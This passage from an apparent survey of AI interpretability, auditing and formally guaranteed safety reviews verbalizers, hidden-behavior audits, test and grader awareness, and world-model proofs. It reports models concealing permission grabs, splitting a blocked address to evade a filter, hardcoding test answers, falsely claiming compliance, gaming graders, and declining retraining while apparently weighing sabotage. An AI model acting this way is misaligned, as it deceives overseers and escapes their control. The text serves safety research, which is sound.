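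Unsupervised methods don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's output mentioned the language long before the model used it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. They suspected faulty training data, and confirmed this when they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. In a separate test on a model organism with a planted hidden motive, the verbalizer helped AI auditors find the motive without access to the data used to plant it.

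The researchers had no record of evaluation awareness to check against, because they regard a model's true belief as unobservable. Instead, they checked whether the verbalizer's readings changed as expected when they changed the situation. Signs of awareness were more common in tests than in real use. Steering the model toward awareness increased these signs, and steering it away decreased them. More realistic test prompts also tended to decrease them, though several of those differences were within the noise. On seven of the 16 evaluations, the verbalizer indicated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, even though the models never mentioned being tested.

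Agreement among the three checks strengthens the evidence, but all three rely on the researchers' judgment of what would make a model suspicious. The steering check is also somewhat circular. Its vectors came from prompts stating that the model was being tested, so the verbalizer might have described the added vector rather than a belief. The researchers use the readings to compare situations and do not claim that a reading of 20% means a model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They also worry that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words, in which case a verbalizer might miss a flaw that a probe could detect.

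### Proofs and estimates from the weights

Compact proofs test an explanation of a network mathematically, so nobody has to judge whether it fits a sample of the network's behavior. Researchers first explain how the network performs a task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how they then turn the explanation into a program that examines the network's weights and computes a guaranteed lower limit on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input would give its exact accuracy, but this quickly takes too much computation. A good explanation lets the program skip most of this work and still guarantee high accuracy, while a poor one leads to a weak guarantee or a long proof.

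So far this has worked at a very small scale. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied it to one-layer networks that pick the largest of several numbers, and found that better understanding led to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was that every explanation leaves out small effects with no apparent pattern. A proof has to assume that all of them hurt the model's performance, and over many steps these assumptions add up until the guarantee is useless.

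One possible way around this is to estimate what the leftover effects typically do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on such estimates, which it calls heuristic arguments. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, gives the basic rule, which is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule covers a network's components as well as its outputs, so it excludes both the inference that behavioral tests rely on and the inference from a probe's known cases to unknown ones.

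ARC demonstrated the idea in May 2026 in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). They estimated the average output of simple networks with random weights over random inputs, without running any inputs through them. The method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, then calculates how each layer's weights change that description until it reaches the output. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had roughly 10 to 100 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

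The results for rare events matter more for safety. The method could estimate the probability of an event that occurs about once in 570,000 inputs, with an error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. A set of 5,695 samples would almost certainly not include the event. If researchers could do the same for a leading AI model, they could estimate its chance of doing something catastrophic without having seen it do so, which would be a real alternative to behavioral evidence.

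That is still a long way off. The method's guarantees cover random networks, but trained networks have structure that the estimates would have to account for. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms, partly because the workings of a finished network could in theory be hidden from anyone who examines it. The ARC researcher admits that they do not fully understand even one such nontrivial problem. Real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, do not follow a neat formula either. ARC is willing to learn about those from samples because it reasons that nothing has optimized nature to fool the observer, while training might have optimized a model to do so. Paul Christiano, who again leads ARC, calls its agenda "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc*.

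Both approaches also need a mathematical statement of what to measure. This is easy to write for a task like picking the largest number, but nobody has written one for deception. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a plan that requires a well-defined function to score a model's outputs or their effects on the world, which one of its researchers calls the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has yet turned that into a precise conjecture. ARC has described its work as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification. If this work succeeds, interpretability would rely much less on behavioral evidence, but it would need a correct specification, as guaranteed safe AI does.

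## Whether interpretability catches failures that behavioral tests miss

Interpretability tools that get their labels from behavior would still be worth having if they found flaws that behavioral tests miss, even if they found few in total. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws. Auditors try to find a flaw without being told what it is, and the researchers compare how often they succeed with different tools. A tool is black-box if it uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box if it also uses the model's activations or weights.

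### Audits of planted behaviors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model that had learned to exploit errors in the reward models that RLHF relies on. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they worked out this hidden objective using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioral attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and failed. This result does not isolate the value of interpretability, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, and searching the data does not require understanding the network.

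Human teams are hard to assemble, and they cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one version subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

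The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behavior, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. Many models confessed to the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained the models further to conceal it. The milder version of this training gave the models evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger version also penalized confessions. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

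The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one extra tool in most conditions. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any matched the planted behavior. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | black-box | 58.0% |
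| User sampling, with a helper model | black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | white-box | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of a reply, and prefilling makes it begin a reply with words the auditor chose. These three tools were no better than chat when the auditor had to write the inputs itself, but they were the best in the study when a helper model generated many varied inputs and returned all the results.

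White-box tools helped on only one group of models, those that had learned their behavior from documents and had the milder concealment training. On these models, the auditor succeeded 40.2% of the time with chat and 46.9% on average with the five white-box tools. One of the five, honesty steering, lowered the success rate by 11 points, partly because steered models admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit. The other four averaged about 51%, but text completion with a helper reached 86.6%.

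Concealment training made the white-box tools less useful. On models with the stronger version of this training, the auditor did 3 to 4 points worse with them than with chat alone. Black-box tools also became less effective, but not on every group of models. Among these models, text completion with a helper still reached 82.6% on those trained on documents. On those trained on conversations, no tool of either type beat chat by more than 2.1 points, so black-box and white-box methods failed on the same quarter of the collection.

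Two auditing tools can complement each other even if one has a lower average success rate. Giving the auditor transcripts from Petri, an automated tester that holds long conversations with a model, lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%. But with those transcripts the auditor recognized models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. It recognized models with a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. A developer would therefore want to use both methods.

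Sheshadri and colleagues describe two cases in which an extra tool made the difference, but neither shows a white-box tool complementing the best black-box tools. In the first case, the models were skeptical of AI regulation. Chat revealed this in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoder features revealed it in 8, and a tool that describes activations in words revealed it in 14. Two of the black-box tools with a helper revealed it in 15. In the second case, the models praised Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped. User sampling helped because the model often invented a user from Anthropic when it had to write a user's message.

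The auditor was partly at fault. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed toward competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Stronger AI auditors than Haiku 4.5, which dates from October 2025, may make better use of such clues. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of supporting software to matter less as agents improve.

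The benchmark's design also favors behavioral methods. The researchers confirmed that each behavior was present by putting the models in situations meant to bring it out and checking their answers, so each flaw in the collection is one that some behavioral test can find. The benchmark therefore cannot include flaws that no available test brings out, which are the ones people most want interpretability to find.

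### When a model misdescribes itself

A black-box auditor can also ask a model to explain its decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much white-box tools add when those explanations are true, false or missing. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it using a rule based on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to cite a false rule based on irrelevant facts, and the rest received no training in explaining themselves.

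An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, worked out a rule and used it to predict 90 more. In some conditions, it also saw the model's explanations or the output of a white-box tool for those ten decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
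| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Simple gradients (white-box) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (white-box) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (white-box) | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. These methods use the weights to calculate how strongly each fact in the input affects the decision, and relevance patching is a refined version of them. The other white-box tools did not reliably help. An AI research agent then tried 78 ways to improve on these results over about 25 hours, and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

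The tools that failed mostly detected which facts were in the input, not which ones the model used. For example, the logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, compared with 56% for relevance patching. Gradient methods also avoid the labeling problem, because nobody has to decide what a pattern of activations means.

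Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here X is a new case and Y is the model's decision in it. D stands for the decisions the auditor has already seen, V for the model's explanation and W for the tool's output. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the best possible predictors with and without W. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X.

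A fair coin flip has an uncertainty of about 0.69 in the units of this formula. If a tool's output reduced the uncertainty about a model's decision by 0.02, accuracy could rise by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation is already enough to predict the decision with certainty, the tool can't improve accuracy.

The limit applies to ideal predictors. A real auditor might also benefit from a tool that points out something already implicit in the decisions, and the results suggest that this happened. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that looked for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and took a majority vote among them. Without using the models' internals, it scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. The program was given the form of the rule and the agent was not, but the score still shows that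 better use of behavioral evidence could provide much of the gain.

The fixed set of ten decisions may also have helped the gradient methods. An auditor free to choose the cases could get similar information by changing one fact at a time and watching whether the decision changed. Relevance patching led by about 10 points when the agent saw only three decisions, and its lead shrank as the number of decisions grew.

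Deceptive alignment is a harder case for behavioral methods. D would then be the model's behavior in tests, Y would be its behavior after release, and V might be a lie. Since D and V would reveal little about Y, the formula would allow a white-box tool to add a great deal, but it doesn't show that any existing tool would. Pando can't show whether one would, because the agent predicted decisions in cases of the same kind as those it had seen.

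### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

White-box tools may perform better on model organisms, whose flaws are planted deliberately, than on models whose flaws emerged gradually in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, which could make planted flaws easier to find.

Training can also damage a model in ways that make white-box tools look worse. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of Pando's car-buying models. Their chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning scored only 47% on a measure of how hard it was to tell apart from the original's. Retraining the models on the same rules with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, undid much of the damage.

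When nine tools were rerun on the retrained models, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Changes in the quality measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. Damaged models may therefore partly explain its poor result in Pando. Similarly, in a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens revealed a model's planted quirk better when the model's general knowledge was closer to the original's.

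Wang and colleagues also planted three biases that a medical model could plausibly absorb from training data. The models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients and suggest low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the age bias harder to find. Without white-box tools, the auditor's success depended strongly on how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

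More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to interpret. A white-box tool revealed more in models with the racial bias when they had better medical knowledge, but less in models with the gender bias when they were better at chatting. These are correlations, and medical knowledge and chat ability are only proxies for realism, so nobody can yet correct the benchmark results for the difference between planted and natural flaws.

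None of these measures captures the feature of deceptive alignment that worries people most, that the model has its own reasons for hiding the flaw. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, but the training did not give them a goal that hiding the flaw would serve. A model with such a goal might hide its flaw better from behavioral tests, but it might also have more internal activity related to hiding, which a white-box tool could detect.

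### Misconduct that nobody planted

Deployed models have flaws that arose on their own, but there is no complete list of these flaws to check findings against. Researchers can still ask how each known flaw was found.

Staff at Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while using Claude Mythos Preview internally, nearly all involving early versions. In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it also stopped every other user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic had not understood the level of risk when it first gave staff access. Its automated behavioral audit, in which an AI investigator tests the model in invented scenarios, had trouble imitating long sessions on networked computers. But interpretability researchers had also taken part in a 24-hour review before staff got access, and the model passed. The review as a whole,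 including its behavioral tests, missed the severity of the problem, which became clear when staff used the model for real work.

White-box analysis then helped establish what the model had been doing. In one session, an early version gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code that removed itself afterwards. The model wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which is a plausible reason. But features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic concluded from readings like these that early versions were aware they were deceiving people, even where this was unclear from the text.

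Anthropic expanded its white-box monitoring for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026 alongside Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards. It ran probes on every transcript for most of the later stages of training. An AI investigator then applied a verbalizer to the most concerning transcripts and looked for conflicts between the readings of the model's internals and its stated reasoning. The table covers six cases from Mythos 5 and one, the emptied files, from Mythos Preview.

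| Case | What flagged it | What the transcript already showed | What white-box readings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked web address | Behavioral audit | The model split the address into pieces in its next command | Signs of a deliberate trick to get past the filter |
| Missing image | Behavioral audit | The model described an image that was not there | Signs that it knew the description was made up |
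| Copied solution | Probe for boredom | The model's reasoning included a decision to use a reference solution, which its final report left out | Signs that it was making up a respectable reason |
| Abandoned search | Probe for instruction violations | The model stopped an "exhaustive" search after one step | A mistaken worry about running out of tokens |
| Emptied files | Feature for guilt | The model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them | Signs that it regarded the workaround as wrong |
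| Request for malware instructions | Probe for sensitivity to monitoring | The model stopped and refused | A suspicion that this was a test |
| Furious writer | Probe for anxiety | The model accepted the criticism politely | A view of the user as abusive |

In five of the seven cases, a white-box tool picked out the transcript, sometimes for an unexpected reason. The questionable act was visible in the transcript in the first five cases, so a monitor that read only the text might have flagged it too. In the other two, the model behaved well, and the white-box readings were the only sign of what it may have been thinking. None of the seven cases combines a harmful act with a transcript that looks innocent.

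That may be because such a case would be very hard to confirm. In another audit of Mythos 5, the investigator asked the model to consent to retraining. It calmly declined and said that it would not sabotage anything, but the verbalizer's output included "weighing sabotage" and described the company as an adversary. If this reflected the model's real attitude, the verbalizer had detected hidden hostility that behavioral tests are likely to miss. Anthropic advises against that reading because the conversation was about the model's autonomy and its objections to retraining, and the verbalizer's output might reflect those themes whether or not the model had adopted them. The model's behavior in this and other audits showed no serious resistance, but that is reassuring only if behavioral tests can be trusted to reveal such hostility.

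Behavioral evidence still influences Anthropic's overall judgment more than interpretability does. In the system card for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Unspoken awareness of tests

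White-box tools have made their most distinctive contribution by estimating how often models recognize tests without saying so. Behavioral evidence had already pointed to the problem. According to the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted in Willison (2025), the model often remarked that it was being tested in scenarios that tempted it to commit crimes such as blackmail. Anthropic inferred that the model was probably also aware of the test when it didn't say so. The company did not trust the results to represent real situations and chose not to publish them in full.

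Anthropic estimated how often Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested. It removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing, then applied a verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns. 83.0% of turns showed no sign of awareness, 9.4% showed an unclear sign and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unspoken. About 29% of conversations showed some unspoken awareness.

A verbalizer that mentioned tests everywhere would have produced similar numbers, so Anthropic also ran its verbalizer on 465 transcripts of real coding work by its staff. Anthropic found unspoken awareness of being tested in seven of about 2,700 turns, and no spoken awareness. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to a difference between tests and ordinary coding, but weaker evidence about how often the model suspects a test, because Anthropic notes that false alarms might be more common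 in real, higher-stakes situations, which many of its audits imitate.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared the verbalizer with probes and with a black-box method, which was to ask the model at the end of each conversation how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three methods indicated a high level of awareness of being tested. An auditor without access to the model's internals could therefore have discovered the problem by asking, although the question itself may make a model suspicious. Anthropic thinks that waiting for the model to mention the test unprompted underestimates its awareness.

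The three methods agreed much less about individual conversations, where their correlations were positive but small. They differed most on audits built from real coding sessions. The probes could barely distinguish these from real use, while the verbalizer and the model's own answers indicated much more awareness. All three measures were higher for scenarios that looked more suspicious to another AI model, so they probably track something real. Anthropic can't tell whether they capture different aspects of awareness or are just inaccurate.

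To find out how Mythos 5 would behave if it did not recognize tests, Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment it had run on Mythos Preview. This time only one of the three directions had a clear effect, the one derived from examples of AI systems behaving differently when observed. Suppressing it made Mythos 5 mention tests less often and misbehave more, mainly by accepting claims of authorization it could not verify and by bypassing steps that required approval. The control directions had similar or smaller effects on misconduct, which makes it harder to attribute the change to test awareness.

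In these experiments, the white-box tool changes the model and a behavioral test measures the result. Together they can reveal behavior that the test alone would miss. But if researchers suppress the wrong direction, the model may still detect that it is being tested, and they would then place too much trust in its good behavior.

### Unspoken awareness of graders

A model can also recognize during training that its work will be scored, and might then learn to please the grader instead of doing the task well. Mythos Preview once had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of small program. It used them anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. The verbalizer's output described this as a signal to possible checkers. The false line was also visible to anyone who read the script.

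Anthropic studied the problem more systematically with a version of Mythos 5. The company sorted its coding exercises by how easily a model could exploit the AI systems that graded them. It then applied the verbalizer to 50 random tokens from each transcript, and a second AI model judged whether the readings showed awareness of a grader. The model usually showed no sign of acting on this awareness. In some transcripts, though, it seemed to be considering how to exploit the grader, and almost all of these came from exercises Anthropic had classed as high-risk.

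The company also ran a black-box monitor, which searched the model's written reasoning for references to instructions that did not exist. In the high-risk exercises, both the monitor and the verbalizer showed grader awareness rising during training, but the monitor flagged far fewer episodes. The behavioral evidence therefore showed the correct trend but may have greatly understated how common grader awareness was. Probes broadly supported the verbalizer's readings, but sparse autoencoders again failed to detect grader awareness.

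When researchers suppressed the directions associated with grader awareness, the model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. Graders also gave it lower scores. A behavioral test could easily count these habits as signs of a careful and honest model, so in this case the white-box evidence changes what they appear to mean. However, the effects were mostly superficial, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misconduct.

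Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real work by Anthropic's staff, so habits that depend on it might weaken after release. When researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common, even though the verbalizer's readings of grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else about the training prompts must also have encouraged the habits. Developers can look for such effects without looking inside the model, by comparing its outputs on training prompts with its outputs on prompts that resemble real use.

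## What a formal safety proof has to take on trust

Researchers use interpretability tools and behavioral tests to find out what a model is likely to do. Guaranteed safe AI is meant to make that unnecessary. Developers would put a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world. It would let an output through only with a proof that the output's effects are acceptable, so the AI system could remain a black box with unknown goals. But the proof is reliable only to the extent that the world model it uses is accurate and the safety specification is correct.

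### What goes into a guarantee

The world model describes what could happen if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification often sets an upper limit, e, on the probability of harm. The verifier takes the world model, the specification, and either the AI system or one of its outputs, and searches for a proof that the limit holds. If it finds one, the resulting proof certificate establishes that if the world behaves as the model describes, the probability of harm is at most e.

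For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that covers the rest of the car, other road users and the weather. They also suggest a specification that ranks driving rules by importance. Without the world model, a verifier could prove facts about the car's commands, such as a limit on the steering angle, but nothing about collisions.

They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

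| Level | World model | What people would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | The training data and the tests |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator's training |
| 2 | A learned range of cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from, say, the scientific literature | The learning method and the choice of test models |
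| 3 | Cause-and-effect models, perhaps written with AI help, that human experts fully audit | The experts |
| 4 | Models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics | The known laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that handwritten models of human users or the world economy would be accurate enough. They expect developers to combine strict models of a system's sensors with looser models of the people around it.

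Specifications vary just as widely. The weakest are rules written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI, while the strongest would encode everything people might want in every context, which nobody knows how to do. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on what people do with the advice. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, which interpretability does not yet provide. Even "nobody can pick this lock" is hard to specify, because a robot arm might open the lock with a key taken from the owner's pocket.

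### The gap between the model and the world

Let d be the total variation distance between the world model and reality. This is the largest difference, over all possible events, between an event's probability in the model and its real probability. Harm is one of those events, so

real probability of harm ≤ e + d

If e = 0.000001 and d = 0.01, the bound is 0.010001, and d accounts for 99.99% of it. A perfect proof (e = 0) would lower the bound only to 0.01, but halving d would almost halve it.

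The bound is a worst case. If the model is wrong only about things that have nothing to do with harm, the real risk would be close to e. But a developer would need evidence for that from data and tests, because the proof takes the model as given and can't supply it.

Testing is slow when harm is rare. If n independent trials produce no harm, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/n. A limit of 0.01 therefore takes 300 trials, but a limit of one in a million takes three million, and after that many harmless trials a developer would need the proof much less. A world model is most useful where its errors on common events, which are easy to measure, also indicate how wrong it could be about rare ones. Engineers have good reasons to expect this when modeling an electrical circuit, but much weaker reasons when modeling a crowd.

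Errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. They suggest that developers could verify a system for a short period and verify it again before it continues.

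An AI system with harmful goals could also exploit the model's errors. Suppose the verifier would approve 10,000 plans, one of which is dangerous in a way the model omits. A system that chose at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the dangerous plan, but a system that knew about the omission could pick it every time. So d has to cover the worst plan the verifier would approve, and tests of typical plans can't establish that. As a partial defense, supporters of guaranteed safe AI have proposed requiring a proof that the approved answer is the only one that meets the specification. The system could then only give that answer or decline. Few practical tasks have a single acceptable answer, but developers could still limit how many acceptable answers the system can choose from.

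The accuracy of the world model has to be checked with tests, but these test the world rather than the AI system. A deceptively aligned model can defeat behavioral tests by recognizing them, but this doesn't make the world model wrong, because physical equipment such as a power grid doesn't recognize when it is being tested. To that extent, guaranteed safe AI is independent of mainstream methods. The argument is weaker if the world model has to cover people or other AI systems, which may change their behavior once they know the rules.

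### The dispute over world models

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made a bolder claim than in the later paper they co-wrote with Dalrymple and colleagues. They argued that AI would soon make it feasible to build powerful general AI systems that provably meet human requirements, and that no other approach guarantees control over such systems.

Hatfield-Dodds responded to both papers in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He maintains a widely used tool for testing software and wants formal verification to be one of several approaches to safety, but he thinks its advocates claim too much. One of his objections is that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. This is a serious problem for proofs about networks, which have so far worked only on tiny networks. Guaranteed safe AI largely avoids it, because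 the verifier can check an output without analyzing the network that produced it.

He also argues that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

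Other critics point to the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that the lander's software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. The critics estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so perfectly verifying the software would leave the other four-fifths. They also doubt that anyone could collect the data needed to model a human body, because a map of a millionth of one brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

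Supporters reply that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the real value is 20 or 40. For modeling human behavior, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterminism, meaning the model lists a set of possible behaviors without giving their probabilities. The verifier then checks the specification against every behavior in the set. If the real behavior is in the set, the bound is e, with no d to add. People still have to take on trust that the set includes the real behavior.

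A more cautious model allows for more behavior, but this leaves the verifier fewer useful actions to approve. Suppose a car needs two seconds to stop. If its model includes pedestrians moving at up to 3 meters per second in any direction, the car has to allow for a pedestrian moving 6 meters. If the model also includes a sprinter at 10 meters per second, the distance is 20 meters, and the car can hardly use a city street. Critics doubt that any model of human psychology could be both cautious enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful, and nobody has produced one.

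The supporters' second reply is that engineers can design systems to make proofs about them feasible. For example, a DNA synthesizer could be designed to make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof would then have to show only that the machine follows the list, which is much easier than predicting what a sequence does in the body. This answers the objection about feasibility, but the proof would still rely on the board's judgment of the biology and would not reveal a mistake in the list.

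Supporters also limit the method to domains that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and some exclude chatbots. Critics complain that supporters use closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but use general AI to argue that it is needed. This complaint is fair if the method is meant to replace alignment training. Hatfield-Dodds adds that explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some general AI systems would remain, along with their risks. Supporters respond that many narrow applications could together cover a lot of valuable work.

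Critics also ask why anyone would monitor a system that comes with a guarantee. Monitors guard against errors in the world model, so they would be redundant only if d in the bound above were zero. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors that compare incoming data with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup system if the two diverge.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Stating them explicitly makes it easier to find a premise that several agendas share, but doesn't make that premise more likely to be true. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a system needs to predict only the effects of the plan it intends to carry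 out, whereas a safety model must cover every plan the verifier might approve. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't read.

### Domains that need little trust

Proofs need the least trust where people themselves made the rules of the "world" in question. The table compares several domains.

| Proof about | What the model must describe | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
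| A program | The rules of the programming language | The compiler, the hardware and the choice of property to prove |
| A cryptographic protocol | The messages an attacker can read or send | Usually, that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve |
| A computer chip | The behavior of its circuits | The manufacturing process |
| A power grid controller | Electrical dynamics, demand and equipment faults | Measurements and the assumed range of conditions |
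| A self-driving car | Roads, weather and other road users | Limits on how people behave |
| The safety of new DNA | How molecules cause disease | Biology that is partly unknown |
| The safety of a chatbot's advice | How people interpret and use advice | A model of human minds and a definition of harm |

*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals from the British research agency ARIA, makes the case for the top of the table. It defines "pure cyber" operations as those that work by sending bits through wires. Because code and hardware determine what such operations can do, the possible attacks are bounded, and engineers could in principle describe them completely. HACMS, an American military research program, provides good evidence that this can work. It produced formally verified control software for real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood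 intense attacks by expert testers.

The definition of pure cyber attacks excludes tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems, compromising suppliers and using physical side channels, which leak information through effects such as power consumption. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber attacks cause 30–40% of the total cost of cyber attacks, so even perfect proofs for all software would not prevent most of the damage.

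A proof about source code also depends on the compiler and the processor. A compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program, and manufacturers often describe a processor's behavior only in ambiguous prose. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. ARIA accepts that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attacks, so it wants an independent "red team" to attack every system its developers verify and find what the proofs left out.

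### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027, is the largest test of the agenda. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 statement of the program's aims, says the program originally set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

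The program has since moved away from that plan. In November 2025 it dropped an £18 million project to develop its own machine learning capabilities and put the money into tools for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also canceled a second round of projects on physical systems because, according to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper does little good if anyone can get equally dangerous AI without one. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and focuses on making society more resilient.

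The cybersecurity call, worth £20 million, opened in May 2026. ARIA planned to fund three to six teams working in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for the red team to attack it and one to review the results. Work was due to start in September. In early December, ARIA was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* page to announce the successful teams "in the coming months", and it had published no red-team results. The program itself has therefore not yet tested whether AI can make high-assurance software practical at scale.

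The new focus requires much less trust in a world model, but it addresses a smaller problem. A verified firewall can block an attack whether a criminal or a misaligned AI system launches it, so it could still protect people if alignment training failed. But it can't stop an AI system that persuades an employee to let it in, or that does harm through actions it has permission to take. In this form, formal verification is a fairly independent layer of protection, but not a substitute for alignment.

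### What cheaper proofs change

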